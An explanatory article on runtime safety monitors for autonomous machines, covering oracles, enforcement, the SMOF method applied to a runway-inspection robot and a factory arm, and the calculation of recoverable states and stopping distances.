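# Safety monitors around autonomous systems: how they are built, what they must trust, and when they prevent or correct

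## What is a safety monitor, and in what sense is it an oracle?

A safety monitor is a component that watches an autonomous system while it runs, compares what it observes with states that people have agreed to treat as safe, and steps in when the system is about to leave them. It does none of the system's ordinary work. A delivery robot needs software to plan a route, steer around pedestrians and find the right door, but its monitor may contain little more than a rule relating speed to the distance ahead. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls this arrangement common in aircraft, railway systems and nuclear power plants. Since 2014, F-16 fighter jets have carried a monitor meant to keep them from flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which this monitor levelled the wings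 and pulled the aircraft out of a dive after a student pilot had passed out in a turn.

### A robot and a wall

Suppose a wheeled robot is driving straight towards a wall. Its *controller* is the part that decides whether to speed up, hold speed or brake. The controller may be ten lines of code or a large neural network, and nobody assumes it is safe. *Sensors* measure the distance to the wall and the speed of the wheels. *Actuators*, here a motor and a brake, turn commands into physical action. The *state* is what one must know about the robot at a given moment to work out what it can do next, which here is its distance from the wall and its speed. A *hazard* is a situation that can lead to harm, such as moving towards something solid.

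Engineers write the limit as a *safety invariant*, a condition on observable quantities that must always hold. The robot's invariant is that its distance to the wall stays above zero. A state that violates any invariant is a *catastrophic state*, which engineers assume leads to harm, and every other state is an *allowed state*.

A system can be in an allowed state and still be certain to leave it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but is certain to. They therefore also require that some action that the brakes can deliver would keep the car in allowed states from then on. A state that passes this stricter test is a *recoverable state*. If the robot can slow down by one metre per second every second, a state two metres from the wall is recoverable only if the robot is approaching the wall at two metres per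 second or less.

A monitor has to watch the edge of the recoverable states, because if it waited for the invariant to fail, it would raise its alarm at the moment of impact. Designers usually add a margin inside that edge. The states in this margin are the *warning states*, where the monitor intervenes. The remaining recoverable states are the *safe states*, where it leaves the controller alone.

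### The test oracle, and what changes in operation

The term "oracle" comes from software testing, where a *test oracle* is a procedure for checking whether a program's outputs are correct. Without one, running the program on many inputs reveals very little. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to William Howden's work of 1978. An oracle need not be sophisticated. In a 1981 passage reproduced on the testing site DevelopSense, Howden says it can be a table, hand-calculated values, simulated results or an informal description of the design.

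Formally, a test is a sequence of stimuli (things done to the system) and observations of what the system did. An oracle D maps such sequences to true or false, and may be undefined for some of them. If a program is meant to square its input, D accepts the sequence "input *i*, output *o*" exactly when *o* = *i*². Barr and colleagues judge D against a hypothetical perfect oracle, the ground truth G. They call D *sound* if G accepts everything that D accepts, and *complete* if D accepts everything that G accepts.

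Soundness and completeness also apply to monitors. An unsound monitor lets some dangers pass (a *missed detection*), and an incomplete one sometimes intervenes when there is no danger (a *false alarm*). Barr and colleagues hold that test oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and there is no reason to expect monitors to be different.

Testing and monitoring are similar enough that engineers have used work from each in the other. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, cites one project that extracted monitors from test specifications and another that used monitoring techniques to build test oracles for a planetary rover's software. However, a tester can let a simulated robot hit a wall, record the failure and start again, whereas with a physical system there is "no way of reverting time and trying something else" (*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially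 Observable Hybrid Systems*, 2018).

A safety monitor must also reach its verdict in time for the system to act on it, whereas a test oracle may run overnight. If the robot is already ten centimetres from the wall, a correct verdict comes too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that detecting an anomaly is useless once safe intervention is no longer feasible. It therefore asks designers to specify, for each monitored condition, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event.

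Monitoring a robot is easier in one respect than proving something about its controller, because the monitor's verdict only has to be correct for the current run, while a proof must cover every run the robot could make.

### A runtime oracle with two events

What does a verdict look like when the run is still going on? "Pass" and "fail" are too coarse, because the story is unfinished. Charafeddine, El-Harake and colleagues (2014), in *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems*, define a *runtime oracle* as a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as events arrive. Each internal state carries one of four verdicts on the sequence of events so far:

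- *true*: the sequence meets the requirement, and nothing that follows can change that;
- *currently true*: it meets the requirement, but some continuation would break it;
- *currently false*: it does not meet the requirement, but some continuation would;
- *false*: it does not meet the requirement, and no continuation can repair it.

If the robot must send at least one position report, the verdict starts at currently false and becomes true for good with the first report. If it must never touch the wall, the verdict starts at currently true and becomes false for good at the first contact. The second requirement is a safety property, which says that nothing bad ever happens. Safety properties never receive the verdict currently false, because later good behaviour cannot undo a violation.

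In the paper's example, event *e*₁ means that a variable is positive, and *e*₂ that it is negative. The requirement, written *e*₁\**e*₂\*, allows any number of *e*₁ followed by any number of *e*₂. If the variable is the robot's velocity towards the wall, *e*₁ means "approaching", *e*₂ means "backing away", and the requirement is that a robot may not approach again once it has backed away. After approach, approach, back away, the verdict is currently true. Another approach makes it permanently false. The oracle needs only three internal states: no backing away so far, backing away seen, and requirement broken.

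Charafeddine and colleagues then turn the oracle into a monitor that corrects the system. They keep every transition that leads to a good verdict. Where an event would lead to the verdict false, they add a detour in which the event occurs, the monitor issues a cancellation, and the system returns to the state it was in before the event. The system can therefore stray from a safety property by at most one event before the monitor corrects it.

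This works for software, where the monitor can store the previous state and restore it. A robot that has rolled half a metre too far cannot be restored in this way, so its monitor must check a move before the motor carries it out. The sequence it checks has to include the next event, and it must determine whether the robot could still stop afterwards. A monitor on a physical system is therefore an oracle in the sense that it returns verdicts on a predicted future as well as on an observed past, and the prediction can be wrong.

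### Reporting, adapting, enforcing

People use the word "monitor" for components with quite different powers. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) sorts them into three groups by the job they do.

In *runtime verification*, the monitor returns a verdict but does not change the system's behaviour. On the robot, it would log "speed limit exceeded" or light a lamp.

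In *runtime adaptation*, the monitor changes something after recognising a pattern of events. It may let a violation happen and then limit the damage or make another violation less likely, for instance by lowering the robot's top speed after a near miss. The change does not have to be about safety, and one of Cassar's examples is switching off redundant processes when the load is light.

*Runtime enforcement* means countering a violation before it happens. The monitor sits between the system and the world, where it can suppress events or insert its own. It could drop the robot's command to accelerate, which is a *preventive intervention*, or issue a command to brake, which is a *corrective intervention*.

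A safety monitor in the full sense is an enforcer, which means it acts on the dangers it detects. This matters when reading claims about monitored systems, because a component that detects every dangerous approach to a wall but only logs it will not prevent a collision.

Cassar sets two standards for an enforcer: it must always enforce the property, and it must not interfere with a system that already satisfies it. Without the second standard, an enforcer could simply keep the robot parked. Masson uses *permissiveness* to mean the amount of useful behaviour a monitor still allows, and reports that automatic methods for generating safety rules often produce rules that are safe but restrict the robot so much that it is useless for its tasks.

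### One idea, many names

Engineers have invented the safety monitor several times. One version came from computer security, where designers already built systems around a "security kernel", a small component that guarantees the security of the whole system. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a kernel could also guarantee safety, and concluded that it could guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not, such as driving into a wall. The guarantee does not cover faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should, such as braking when a person steps out. Wika and Knight adopted the design in *A Safety Kernel Architecture* so that engineers could verify properties of a small kernel instead of large amounts of application software.

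Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence coined their own terms. Masson lists the *safety bag* (1991), the *safety manager* and the *guardian agent* (both 2000) and the *emergency layer* (2011), all of them components separate from the main control channel. Control engineers developed the *Simplex architecture*, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. Its monitor switches from an unverified controller to a verified fallback. Aerospace engineers now mostly say *runtime assurance*, and the standards body ASTM International published a standard practice under that name for aircraft in 2021. Hobbs and colleagues also list emergency braking, sandboxing, active safety and half a dozen other aliases. A *safety filter* is a monitor that changes each command as little as possible, and a *shield* is a monitor computed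 from a formal specification to restrict a learning agent.

### Why a simple monitor is attractive

Safety monitors are appealing because it is hard to show directly that a learned controller is safe. In civil aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one expected about once in a billion flight hours. That is some 114,000 years, so no one can realistically establish such a rate for a neural network through flight tests. The alternative is mathematical proof, which is usually infeasible for learned controllers of significant size.

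The robot's controller has to find the way, keep to a schedule and avoid annoying people. The monitor has a simpler task, which requires only distance, speed and the strength of the brakes. Hobbs and colleagues argue that verifying the monitor does not get harder as the controller grows more complex, and need not be repeated when the controller changes. In their view, a monitor raises confidence in a system whose controller already deserves some, but does not make every controller acceptable.

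*LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a recent example of such verification, is a monitor for robots that work beside people. It is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs. The monitor classes the current risk as safe, warning, danger or emergency. It slows the robot in response to a warning, and triggers a protective stop for danger and an emergency stop for an emergency. One of its proven theorems is that, for every configuration and every runtime state, the monitor lets the robot carry on unrestricted only if it has assessed the risk as safe. Testing could not establish this, because it cannot cover every state.

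But the theorem is about the state the monitor receives. If the data show a worker two metres from the arm when the worker is actually right next to it, the worker is in danger even though the theorem still holds.

*Certified Control* (2021) raises this difficulty for self-driving cars. A monitor should be verifiable, tolerant (intervening only when it must) and sensitive (protecting the car across a wide range of typical conditions). The paper argues that a conventional monitor for a car can have any two of these properties but not all three, because being both tolerant and sensitive takes sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify. It concludes that such monitors are useful but not sufficient to make the car safe. The argument looks right for city streets. It is much weaker where a few measurable quantities determine the danger, as with the robot and its wall, so the case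 for a simple monitor depends a good deal on how simple the hazard is.

A monitor also adds hardware and software that can fail, more evidence to gather for certification, and another target for attackers. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would do the job or where nothing critical is at stake. They also raise the old question of who checks the checker, since a second monitor to watch the first would need a third to watch it.

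### What the guarantee assumes

The promise that a monitored robot will not hit the wall is conditional, and the conditions lie mostly outside the monitor's own code.

People must have agreed on the right states for the monitor to check. A rule about walls, for example, does not cover stairs. In 2017 a security robot patrolling office buildings in Washington fell down a flight of stairs and landed in a fountain, an accident that Masson recounts. The monitor must also have time to receive its data, produce a verdict and issue a command while the robot can still stop.

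A monitor needs accurate sensor readings. A year before the fountain incident, a robot of the same model drove into a toddler at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley. The child had fallen to the ground, and the robot failed to detect him. A monitor using the same readings would have had no basis for intervening.

The actuators must also do what the monitor commands. The two-metre stopping distance from two metres per second assumed a certain deceleration. On a wet floor the brakes may deliver only half of it, so the robot needs four metres to stop, and a verdict that would be correct on a dry floor comes two metres too late.

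## Who decides which states are safe, and how are they written down?

Before a monitor can enforce a limit, people have to set the limit and write it in a form that a machine can check. Engineers do most of this work, but regulators, operators and customers decide parts of it too. LAAS-CNRS, a French public research laboratory, has developed SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework), a method that covers every step from hazard to rule. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists three companies whose robots served as test cases: Kuka (manufacturing), Sterela (airport maintenance) and Kuhn (livestock feeding). Masson's thesis, which extends SMOF, works through the Sterela robot in full and part of the Kuka one.

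### A runway robot and ten hazards

Sterela's prototype robot measures the brightness of the lights along airport runways, a job that people otherwise do, typically between one and four in the morning. It has four wheels and a light sensor that sticks out from its side. The sensor passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second. An operator supervises the robot with a tablet from the end of the runway but cannot see it.

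To find the hazards, Masson and Sterela used HAZOP-UML. In this method, analysts draw the mission as a sequence of messages between the operator and the robot, then combine each message with guide words such as "no" or "other than" and work out what would happen. "Load the map" combined with "other than" means the operator loads the wrong map. The robot might then plan a route through a prohibited zone, so the analysts rated the severity high. They recommended marking the zones physically, so that the robot could detect them even with the wrong map, and having the monitor track the distance to them.

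The drawings contained 47 messages and 24 conditions, which produced 1,623 deviations. The analysts found an interpretation for 226 of these and gave 97 a severity above zero. From those they extracted ten highly critical hazards.

The monitor handles only four of the ten hazards: dangerous speed, entry into a prohibited zone, collision with an obstacle, and failure to clear the runway for a plane's emergency landing. A hazard qualifies only if the monitor has some means of preventing it. Masson leaves five others to operating rules: a runway still open to planes, too little battery charge, lamps not properly checked, an unavailable operator, and a fall while people load or unload the robot. For instance, a monitor on the robot cannot close a runway to aircraft, so the control tower has to approve the mission. Masson assigns the last hazard, debris left on the runway, to the robot's mechanical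 structure, presumably because no command to the motors would stop a loose part from falling off.

### From a hazard to a rule

The next step is to restate each hazard as a safety invariant. This is easy for dangerous speed, where the invariant is *v* < *v*max. It was much harder for the blocked runway, because no sensor measures whether someone could clear it in time. The analysts rejected an automatic evacuation procedure and decided that the operator would fetch the robot by hand, which requires knowing where it is. The robot regularly sends its position, and the analysts treated these data as reliable, so only a broken connection could keep the operator from knowing the robot's position. The invariant became "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational".

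That invariant is very different from the hazard "impossible to free the runway", and every step between them involved a judgement. Masson says that no method exists for this part of the work, which relies on the analysts' expertise. Another team could reasonably derive a different invariant from the same hazard.

Once the invariant is fixed, the analysts divide each observed quantity into a few classes. For speed there are three:

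- *v* = 0: below the safety margin (a safe state);
- *v* = 1: inside the margin (a warning state);
- *v* = 2: at or above the limit (a catastrophic state).

They also enter what is physically impossible, such as speed jumping from class 0 to class 2. SMOF then marks a state as a warning state if the system could reach a catastrophic state from it in one step. The required width of the margin is calculated separately and depends on how fast the monitor reacts and how well the brakes work.

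The analysts then describe the interventions available to the monitor. Each has an effect and may have preconditions. Braking, for example, has the effect of keeping the speed class from rising. Its precondition is that the robot was in class 0 one step earlier, because a robot that has been in the margin for a while may already be so close to the limit that it is too late to brake.

The remaining step is to decide which intervention to use in each warning state. LAAS-CNRS describes writing and checking such rules by hand as tedious and error-prone, so SMOF includes a tool that searches for them. The tool uses a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a model can reach and reports whether a given property holds. The tool tries assignments of interventions to warning states, abandons unpromising ones early, and returns those that satisfy the requirements. For the speed limit,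 the only solution is to brake whenever the speed enters the margin.

### What the robot must still be able to do

SMOF checks its rules for permissiveness as well as safety, and measures permissiveness by which states the robot can still reach. *Simple permissiveness* means that the robot can reach every non-catastrophic state from its starting state. *Universal permissiveness* means that it can do so from wherever it is, so no intervention may permanently block part of its normal behaviour.

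SMOF writes these requirements in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about all the ways in which a system could develop. A means "on every path" and E "on at least one path", while G means "at every point along the path" and F "at some point along the path". With *cata* for the catastrophic states and *s* for any state that is not catastrophic, the requirements are:

- safety: AG(¬*cata*);
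- simple permissiveness: EF(*s*), for every *s*;
- universal permissiveness: AG(EF(*s*)), for every *s*.

The rule for prohibited zones satisfies simple permissiveness but not universal permissiveness. The monitor's only intervention there is a full stop, which it triggers when the robot comes too close to a zone. The robot then can't move away from the zone, so the tool returns no solution when universal permissiveness is required. A person has to walk out, move the robot and restart it, which may be acceptable on an airfield at night but would not be on another planet or a seabed.

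### The Kuka arm

The Kuka robot, an arm on a mobile platform, carries objects around a factory that it shares with human workers. One of its invariants is that the arm must not extend beyond the platform while the platform is moving at or above a certain speed. Three speed ranges and two arm positions give six states, and only the state where the platform is moving fast with the arm extended is catastrophic.

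Suppose the monitor can only brake. If the robot were driving fast with its arm folded, the arm could extend at any moment, and braking would come too late. The monitor therefore has to brake whenever the speed enters the margin, whatever the arm is doing. This is safe, but it fails even simple permissiveness, because the robot can never reach the harmless state of driving fast with its arm folded.

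The engineers repaired this by adding a second intervention, which stops a folded arm from extending. With both available, the tool found a single strategy:

| Speed | Arm | Braking alone | Braking and arm block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Folded | No action | No action |
| Low | Extended | No action | No action |
| In the margin | Folded | Brake | Block the arm |
| In the margin | Extended | Brake | Brake |
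| Too fast for an extended arm | Folded | Out of reach | Block the arm |
| Too fast for an extended arm | Extended | Catastrophic, out of reach | Catastrophic, out of reach |

The robot can now drive fast with its arm folded, and slow down again before extending it.

New interventions cost money, since someone has to add an actuator or make an existing one reliable enough to trust. Masson points out that the engineers could instead have asked whether the robot needs to drive that fast. If carrying objects around the factory never requires it, braking alone is good enough. Masson's extension of SMOF lets engineers list the functions the robot must keep, instead of requiring that it be able to reach every harmless state. LAAS-CNRS reports that this general form of permissiveness is so demanding that it is often the reason the tool finds no solution.

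A third option is to weaken the safety requirement itself. The same robot carries open boxes, and the original invariant was that it must not tilt a gripped box beyond a certain angle. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not stop a tilted gripper from closing on a box, so no safe strategy existed. The industrial partner then said that parts falling inside the storage area were not very dangerous because they would not fall far, so the analysts limited the invariant to the rest of the factory. The partner's view of an acceptable accident thus changed the definition of a catastrophic state, at least for a time. The analysts later found that locking the gripper while it was tilted would have met the original requirement.

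### Where the search gives out

Collision was the most difficult of the runway robot's invariants because the robot has to work very close to the lamps without hitting them, so its warning states are also its working states. Its two original laser scanners could not distinguish a lamp, which fits under the light sensor, from a person, who does not. The design needed a third scanner and a new intervention that restricts turns towards the lamps. With these, the monitor stops the robot when a tall obstacle comes close and restricts its turn when a low one does.

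These rules rest on assumptions that people made. One is that low obstacles stay still, so an animal on the runway would not fit the model. Another is that there are no vehicles on the runway, because an operating rule forbids them. Sterela therefore calculated the stopping distance for pedestrians walking at about 5 kilometres per hour.

A first model, with a single obstacle reduced to a point, had 16 warning states. Two interventions give four options in each state (neither, either one, or both), so there were 4¹⁶, or about 4 billion, possible assignments, which the tool could handle. A more realistic model with several obstacles of different sizes had 94 warning states and about 4 × 10⁵⁶ assignments, and the tool found no solution in a reasonable time. Masson wrote the rules by hand, using the small model as a guide, and the model checker confirmed that they were safe and universally permissive.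 Checking a proposed set of rules is far easier than searching for one, so the method can still be useful when the automatic search fails, if someone has a good idea of what the rules should be.

### Rules that conflict

SMOF handles each invariant separately to keep the models small, but all the rules run on the same robot and can conflict. Masson gives the example of a self-driving car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to accelerate when the car behind is too close. Each rule is sensible on its own, but in dense traffic both can apply at once.

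To look for such conflicts, the analysts merge the models. The speed limit divides speed into three classes and the collision rule into two (standing and moving), so the merged model uses four: standing still, moving below the margin, in the margin, and over the limit. The analysts then list the pairs of interventions that must never coincide, and for each pair *i* and *j* the model checker tests AG¬(*i* ∧ *j*), meaning that no reachable state triggers both. It also retests permissiveness, because a rule written for one invariant may block states that another model had left open. The four sets of rules for the runway robot passed these checks. The model checker easily detects an outright contradiction, such as both raising and lowering the same quantity, but the analysts must identify less obvious clashes themselves.

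### Who has to agree

A self-driving car involves many more people than the runway robot, which had one manufacturer and a handful of analysts. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes how such people worked together in a German research project with four prototype vehicles. Communication remained a central difficulty, and people were often unsure who needed which information. The paper proposes a process that involves safety engineers, who set the requirements; system architects, who know what is connected to what; function experts, who know how each component can fail; and a coordinator, who brings them together and documents the decisions.

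Schubert and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Safety engineers may want to monitor the probability that the car fails to detect a pedestrian, but the car cannot measure this directly while driving. Function experts would suggest substitutes, such as the perception software's estimates of its own uncertainty, or the weather and the time of day. The monitored quantity is therefore a compromise between what matters for safety and what the car can measure. Schubert and colleagues assume that companies such as Waymo have defined processes for making these choices, but they know of none that is public, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge them.

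Some things are hard to write as rules because specification languages usually refer to quantities such as position and speed, whereas many newer systems work on learned representations, the internal codes that a neural network computes from camera images. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls this a "fundamental mismatch" and proposes a new way to write specifications for these systems. In practice, monitoring is mostly simpler. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed 34 developers on how they monitor behaviour at runtime, and the most frequent answer was checking the values and ranges of variables (29 per cent), ahead of monitoring requirements (21 per cent).

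### Justifying the choice

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems through the Analysis of Safety Arguments*, address how a developer can show that a list of monitored conditions is long enough. They start from the *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They take its claims one at a time, look for anything in operation that could prove the claim wrong, and then specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what value should trigger a reaction.

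One claim in their example is that a car's object detection meets its safety requirement. Too many missed pedestrians would refute this, so the developer counts missed detections across the fleet and reacts when the number per 1,000 miles is more than 10 per cent above the rate found in testing. Other triggers include camera images unlike those used in testing, an unapproved software version, and a camera not calibrated for six months.

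Most of these checks are too slow to brake a car in time, and some are just paperwork. They monitor whether the safety case still holds, and the response may be a lower speed limit or, in extreme cases, grounding the fleet. An advantage is that each check has a stated reason, so a critic can point to a claim that has no check. So far Hawkins and Ryan Conmy have only shown the method on a simplified example, and the method can be no better than the safety case it starts from.

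### From aviation documents to specifications

In aviation, regulators and standards bodies have already written down much of what counts as safe, though in prose. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) sorts these rules into five levels. The lowest three (item, system and aircraft) come from existing standards for manned aircraft, and Schirmer adds mission and operation for autonomous ones. An item-level rule might require a laser sensor to deliver at least one valid measurement every second. An aircraft-level rule might require the altimeter to show a climb within one second of the command. An operation-level rule could require a drone to begin a safe landing within 30 seconds of an emergency helicopter entering the airspace.

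For medium-risk drone flights in the European Union, the operator has to assess the risks of the planned operation and describe it, including the volume of air in which the drone may fly. Schirmer's tool FencyCreator converts this volume, drawn as a polygon on a map, into a *geofence*, a virtual boundary written in a language from which software can generate a monitor. During the flight, the monitor checks whether the line between the drone's last two positions crosses any side of the polygon. If it does, the monitor ends the flight.

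In simulations, a small gyrocopter that cut its engine at the boundary sometimes drifted out of its 1,200-metre buffer in a strong breeze. The rule accurately copied the document, but the document's allowance for wind was too small. Schirmer proposed enlarging the buffer or forbidding flights in such wind.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, took a similar approach with the German aircraft manufacturer Volocopter. They drew their specifications from official standards and discussions with flight engineers, and tested them first on recorded flights, then in simulation, on the real hardware and in test flights, though not every monitor reached the flight stage. The specifications stayed stable throughout, while the software connecting them to the aircraft kept changing. This stability is useful for certification because the aircraft flies with the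 same specification that an engineer reviewed.

Formal specifications can be wrong. Schirmer considers them less prone to error than handwritten code, but warns that their errors tend to be subtler. A tool that checks specifications against stated assumptions found critical, previously unknown bugs in existing avionics specifications.

### Hazards that nobody listed

The main objection to all this is that a monitor enforces only the limits someone thought of. HAZOP-UML begins with diagrams of the mission, so analysts can easily miss whatever the diagrams leave out. Masson concedes that such analyses are systematic but not exhaustive.

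However, a single rule about states can cover many causes. The speed limit protects against a software bug, a mistaken command or a fault that nobody has imagined, as long as the result is excessive speed. Ten hazards could therefore stand in for a much longer list of things that might go wrong. This works well for familiar kinds of harm, provided the unknown cause does not also corrupt what the monitor observes. A wrong map could have misled both the controller and the monitor, so the analysts wanted physical markings around the prohibited zones. Such rules do not help with a kind of harm that nobody has considered, such as a staircase when the designers have only thought about walls.

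Software can also propose the invariants. Masson mentions a project that inferred rules from records of a drone's behaviour, for example that the drone can land only if the platform is horizontal. This approach requires extensive testing and works only in limited scenarios.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's more practical reply is to monitor the assumptions behind the list as well. If a car's camera images no longer resemble those used in testing, the car has left the conditions that people analysed, and it can slow down before anyone knows what the new danger is. They also want the responsible organisation to review the safety case periodically and add monitors as it learns. This closes gaps sooner, but some will still be found only through an accident.

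## How early must the monitor act?

To decide when the monitor should step in, engineers with a complete list of limits must still work out how wide the band of warning states must be, in metres or seconds. The width depends on where the recoverable states end. If the band is too narrow, the monitor will brake too late to keep the robot from hitting the wall.

### Which states can still be saved

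A set of states is *forward invariant* under a controller if a system that starts in the set and follows that controller never leaves it. The set of all allowed states is seldom forward invariant, because brakes and engines have limited strength.

Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of allowed states that some controller can make forward invariant. The largest such set is the *viability kernel*, which contains exactly the recoverable states. Control engineers often call any set of this kind a "safe set". The name can be confusing because a state at the set's edge is recoverable but leaves the monitor no time to spare.

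In practice a monitor often has only one fallback, so it can treat a state as safe only if that fallback would work from there. Suppose a robot's fallback is to brake in a straight line. If the robot could avoid a collision only by swerving, its state is in the viability kernel, but the monitor has to treat it as unsafe.

### The wall, worked out

Hobbs and colleagues calculate the viability kernel for a vehicle driving straight at a wall. The wall is at position zero and the vehicle's position, *x*₁, is negative, so its distance from the wall is −*x*₁. Its speed towards the wall is *x*₂. The controller chooses an acceleration *u* between −1 and 1, here in metres per second squared. A state is allowed if *x*₁ is at most zero, so the vehicle may stop just touching the wall.

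Under full braking the speed drops by one metre per second every second, so the vehicle stops after *x*₂ seconds. Its average speed over that time is half of *x*₂, and it covers *x*₂²/2 metres. The state is recoverable if the distance to the wall is at least that long, which gives the condition

*h* = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂² ≥ 0, for *x*₂ above zero.

If the vehicle is standing still or moving away, every allowed state is recoverable.

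At a distance of 8 metres the condition becomes 16 − *x*₂² ≥ 0, so the highest recoverable speed is 4 metres per second. At 2 metres it was 2 metres per second, so four times the distance permits only twice the speed. A vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second at 8 metres needs 12.5 metres to stop. Even at full braking, it hits the wall two seconds later at 3 metres per second. During those two seconds its state is still allowed, but it can no longer avoid the collision.

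This is the largest recoverable set for two reasons. No available command slows the vehicle more than *u* = −1, so if full braking fails, every other command fails too. While the vehicle approaches the wall, *h* changes at the rate −2*x*₂(1 + *u*), which is zero under full braking. So if *h* is at or above zero when full braking starts, it stays at or above zero until the vehicle stops.

Half of *h* also has a simple meaning. It is the gap that would remain between the vehicle and the wall after an emergency stop begun now. Any command other than full braking uses up some of that gap, and the monitor has to start the fallback when *h* falls to a small positive threshold. (Hobbs and colleagues print this switching condition with the inequality reversed, so that the fallback would run while *h* is above the threshold. Their algorithms have it the right way round.)

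### From the formula to a stopping distance

The calculation so far assumes that the brakes act the instant the danger appears. A real machine needs time to measure, compute and apply the brakes, and it keeps moving meanwhile. If it holds its speed *v* during the delay and then brakes with deceleration *a*,

distance needed = *v*²/(2*a*) + *v* × delay.

A machine moving at 10 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. It travels 5 metres during the delay and 10 metres while braking, so it needs 15 metres to stop.

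This figure is too low if the controller might speed up during the delay, and a monitor that makes no assumptions about the controller has to allow for that. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives a stricter formula in which the robot accelerates as hard as it can until the next decision. It also covers obstacles that move towards the robot up to some maximum speed. With an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the figures become:

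| | Controller holds its speed | Controller accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the delay | 5 m | 5.625 m |
| Speed when braking starts | 10 m/s | 12.5 m/s |
| Braking distance | 10 m | 15.625 m |
| Total for a stationary obstacle | 15 m | 21.25 m |
| Total for a person approaching at 1.5 m/s | 18.75 m | 25.75 m |

Half a second of unwanted acceleration adds more than six metres to the robot's stopping distance, mostly because the robot then has to brake from a higher speed.

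These figures also determine the width of the warning band. At 10 metres per second, a robot that starts braking now can stop within 10 metres, so any state with more room than that is recoverable. But if the controller might accelerate until the next decision, the monitor must step in as soon as a stationary obstacle is within 21.25 metres. Every state between these two distances is a warning state. At 2 metres per second, the band runs from 0.4 to 3.65 metres. A margin of fixed width would therefore be too narrow at high speed or needlessly wide at low speed.

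The 2016 work proves its rule with KeYmaera, a program for checking proofs about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. The proof holds for every value of the braking strength, acceleration and delay, and for both curved and straight paths. Engineers can also use the rule to check the decisions of controllers that the proof does not cover. However, the proof cannot show that the model fits a particular robot. It also requires an upper bound on the delay, because without one the robot's control software might never run.

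For moving obstacles, engineers also have to decide what the robot is responsible for. Under *passive safety*, the robot must have stopped before any contact, so a cyclist riding into a stationary robot does not count as a failure. *Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to stop where the cyclist still has room to brake. If the cyclist is travelling at 5 metres per second, takes a second to react and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the robot must leave another 10 metres. The stricter definition makes the recoverable set smaller, so the monitor has to act earlier.

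### Computing the boundary beforehand

For a vehicle and a wall, a few lines of algebra give the boundary of the recoverable states. Most systems are not so simple, and engineers then turn to numerical methods, of which *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is the standard one. As *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) sets out, the method starts from a function *ℓ* that is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in unacceptable ones, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It then assigns each state the value

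*V* = sup inf *ℓ*,

where the infimum, in effect the lowest value, is taken over time and the supremum, in effect the highest, over all the ways of controlling the system. In other words, one looks at the closest approach to danger under each possible series of commands, and *V* records the best of these. For the vehicle approaching the wall, *V* is simply *h*/2. At 8 metres and 3 metres per second it is 3.5 metres.

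Most of the computation happens in advance, when engineers compute the boundary. After that, the monitor only has to look up or evaluate one number. A common way to compute *V* is on a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 grid values for each quantity, position and speed along a line require 10,000 points, while position and speed in three dimensions require a trillion.

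There are several ways around this, each with a drawback. One is to use a smaller set that is easier to find. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a weight on a damped spring, whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. A standard method yields an ellipse that is forward invariant and covers about 69 per cent of the allowed square. But the ellipse excludes a weight at rest at position 0.95, which would swing back towards the centre without breaking either limit. A monitor that relied on the ellipse would intervene there unnecessarily.

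A second option is to build the safe set from recorded data. The method in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) needs no equations of motion, only a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can differ between neighbouring states. It guarantees that the resulting set lies inside the true one, but it still uses a grid, so the explosion in size remains.

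Engineers can also train a neural network to approximate the boundary. This works for larger systems, but *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) notes that it loses the theoretical guarantee, and that learned filters in many cases still let some runs become unsafe. This is a serious drawback, because a safety monitor's main attraction is that people can verify it.

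### Simulating the fallback at run time

The alternative is never to draw the boundary at all. Each time the controller issues a command, the monitor can test the one state that matters:

1. It predicts the state to which the command would lead by the next check.
2. From that state, it simulates the fallback manoeuvre for a fixed time.
3. It accepts the command if the simulated path stays in allowed states and ends in a small set already known to be recoverable. Otherwise it starts the fallback at once.

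If the monitor rejects a command, the fallback should still work, because the monitor accepted the previous command only after simulating a successful recovery from the state the system is in now.

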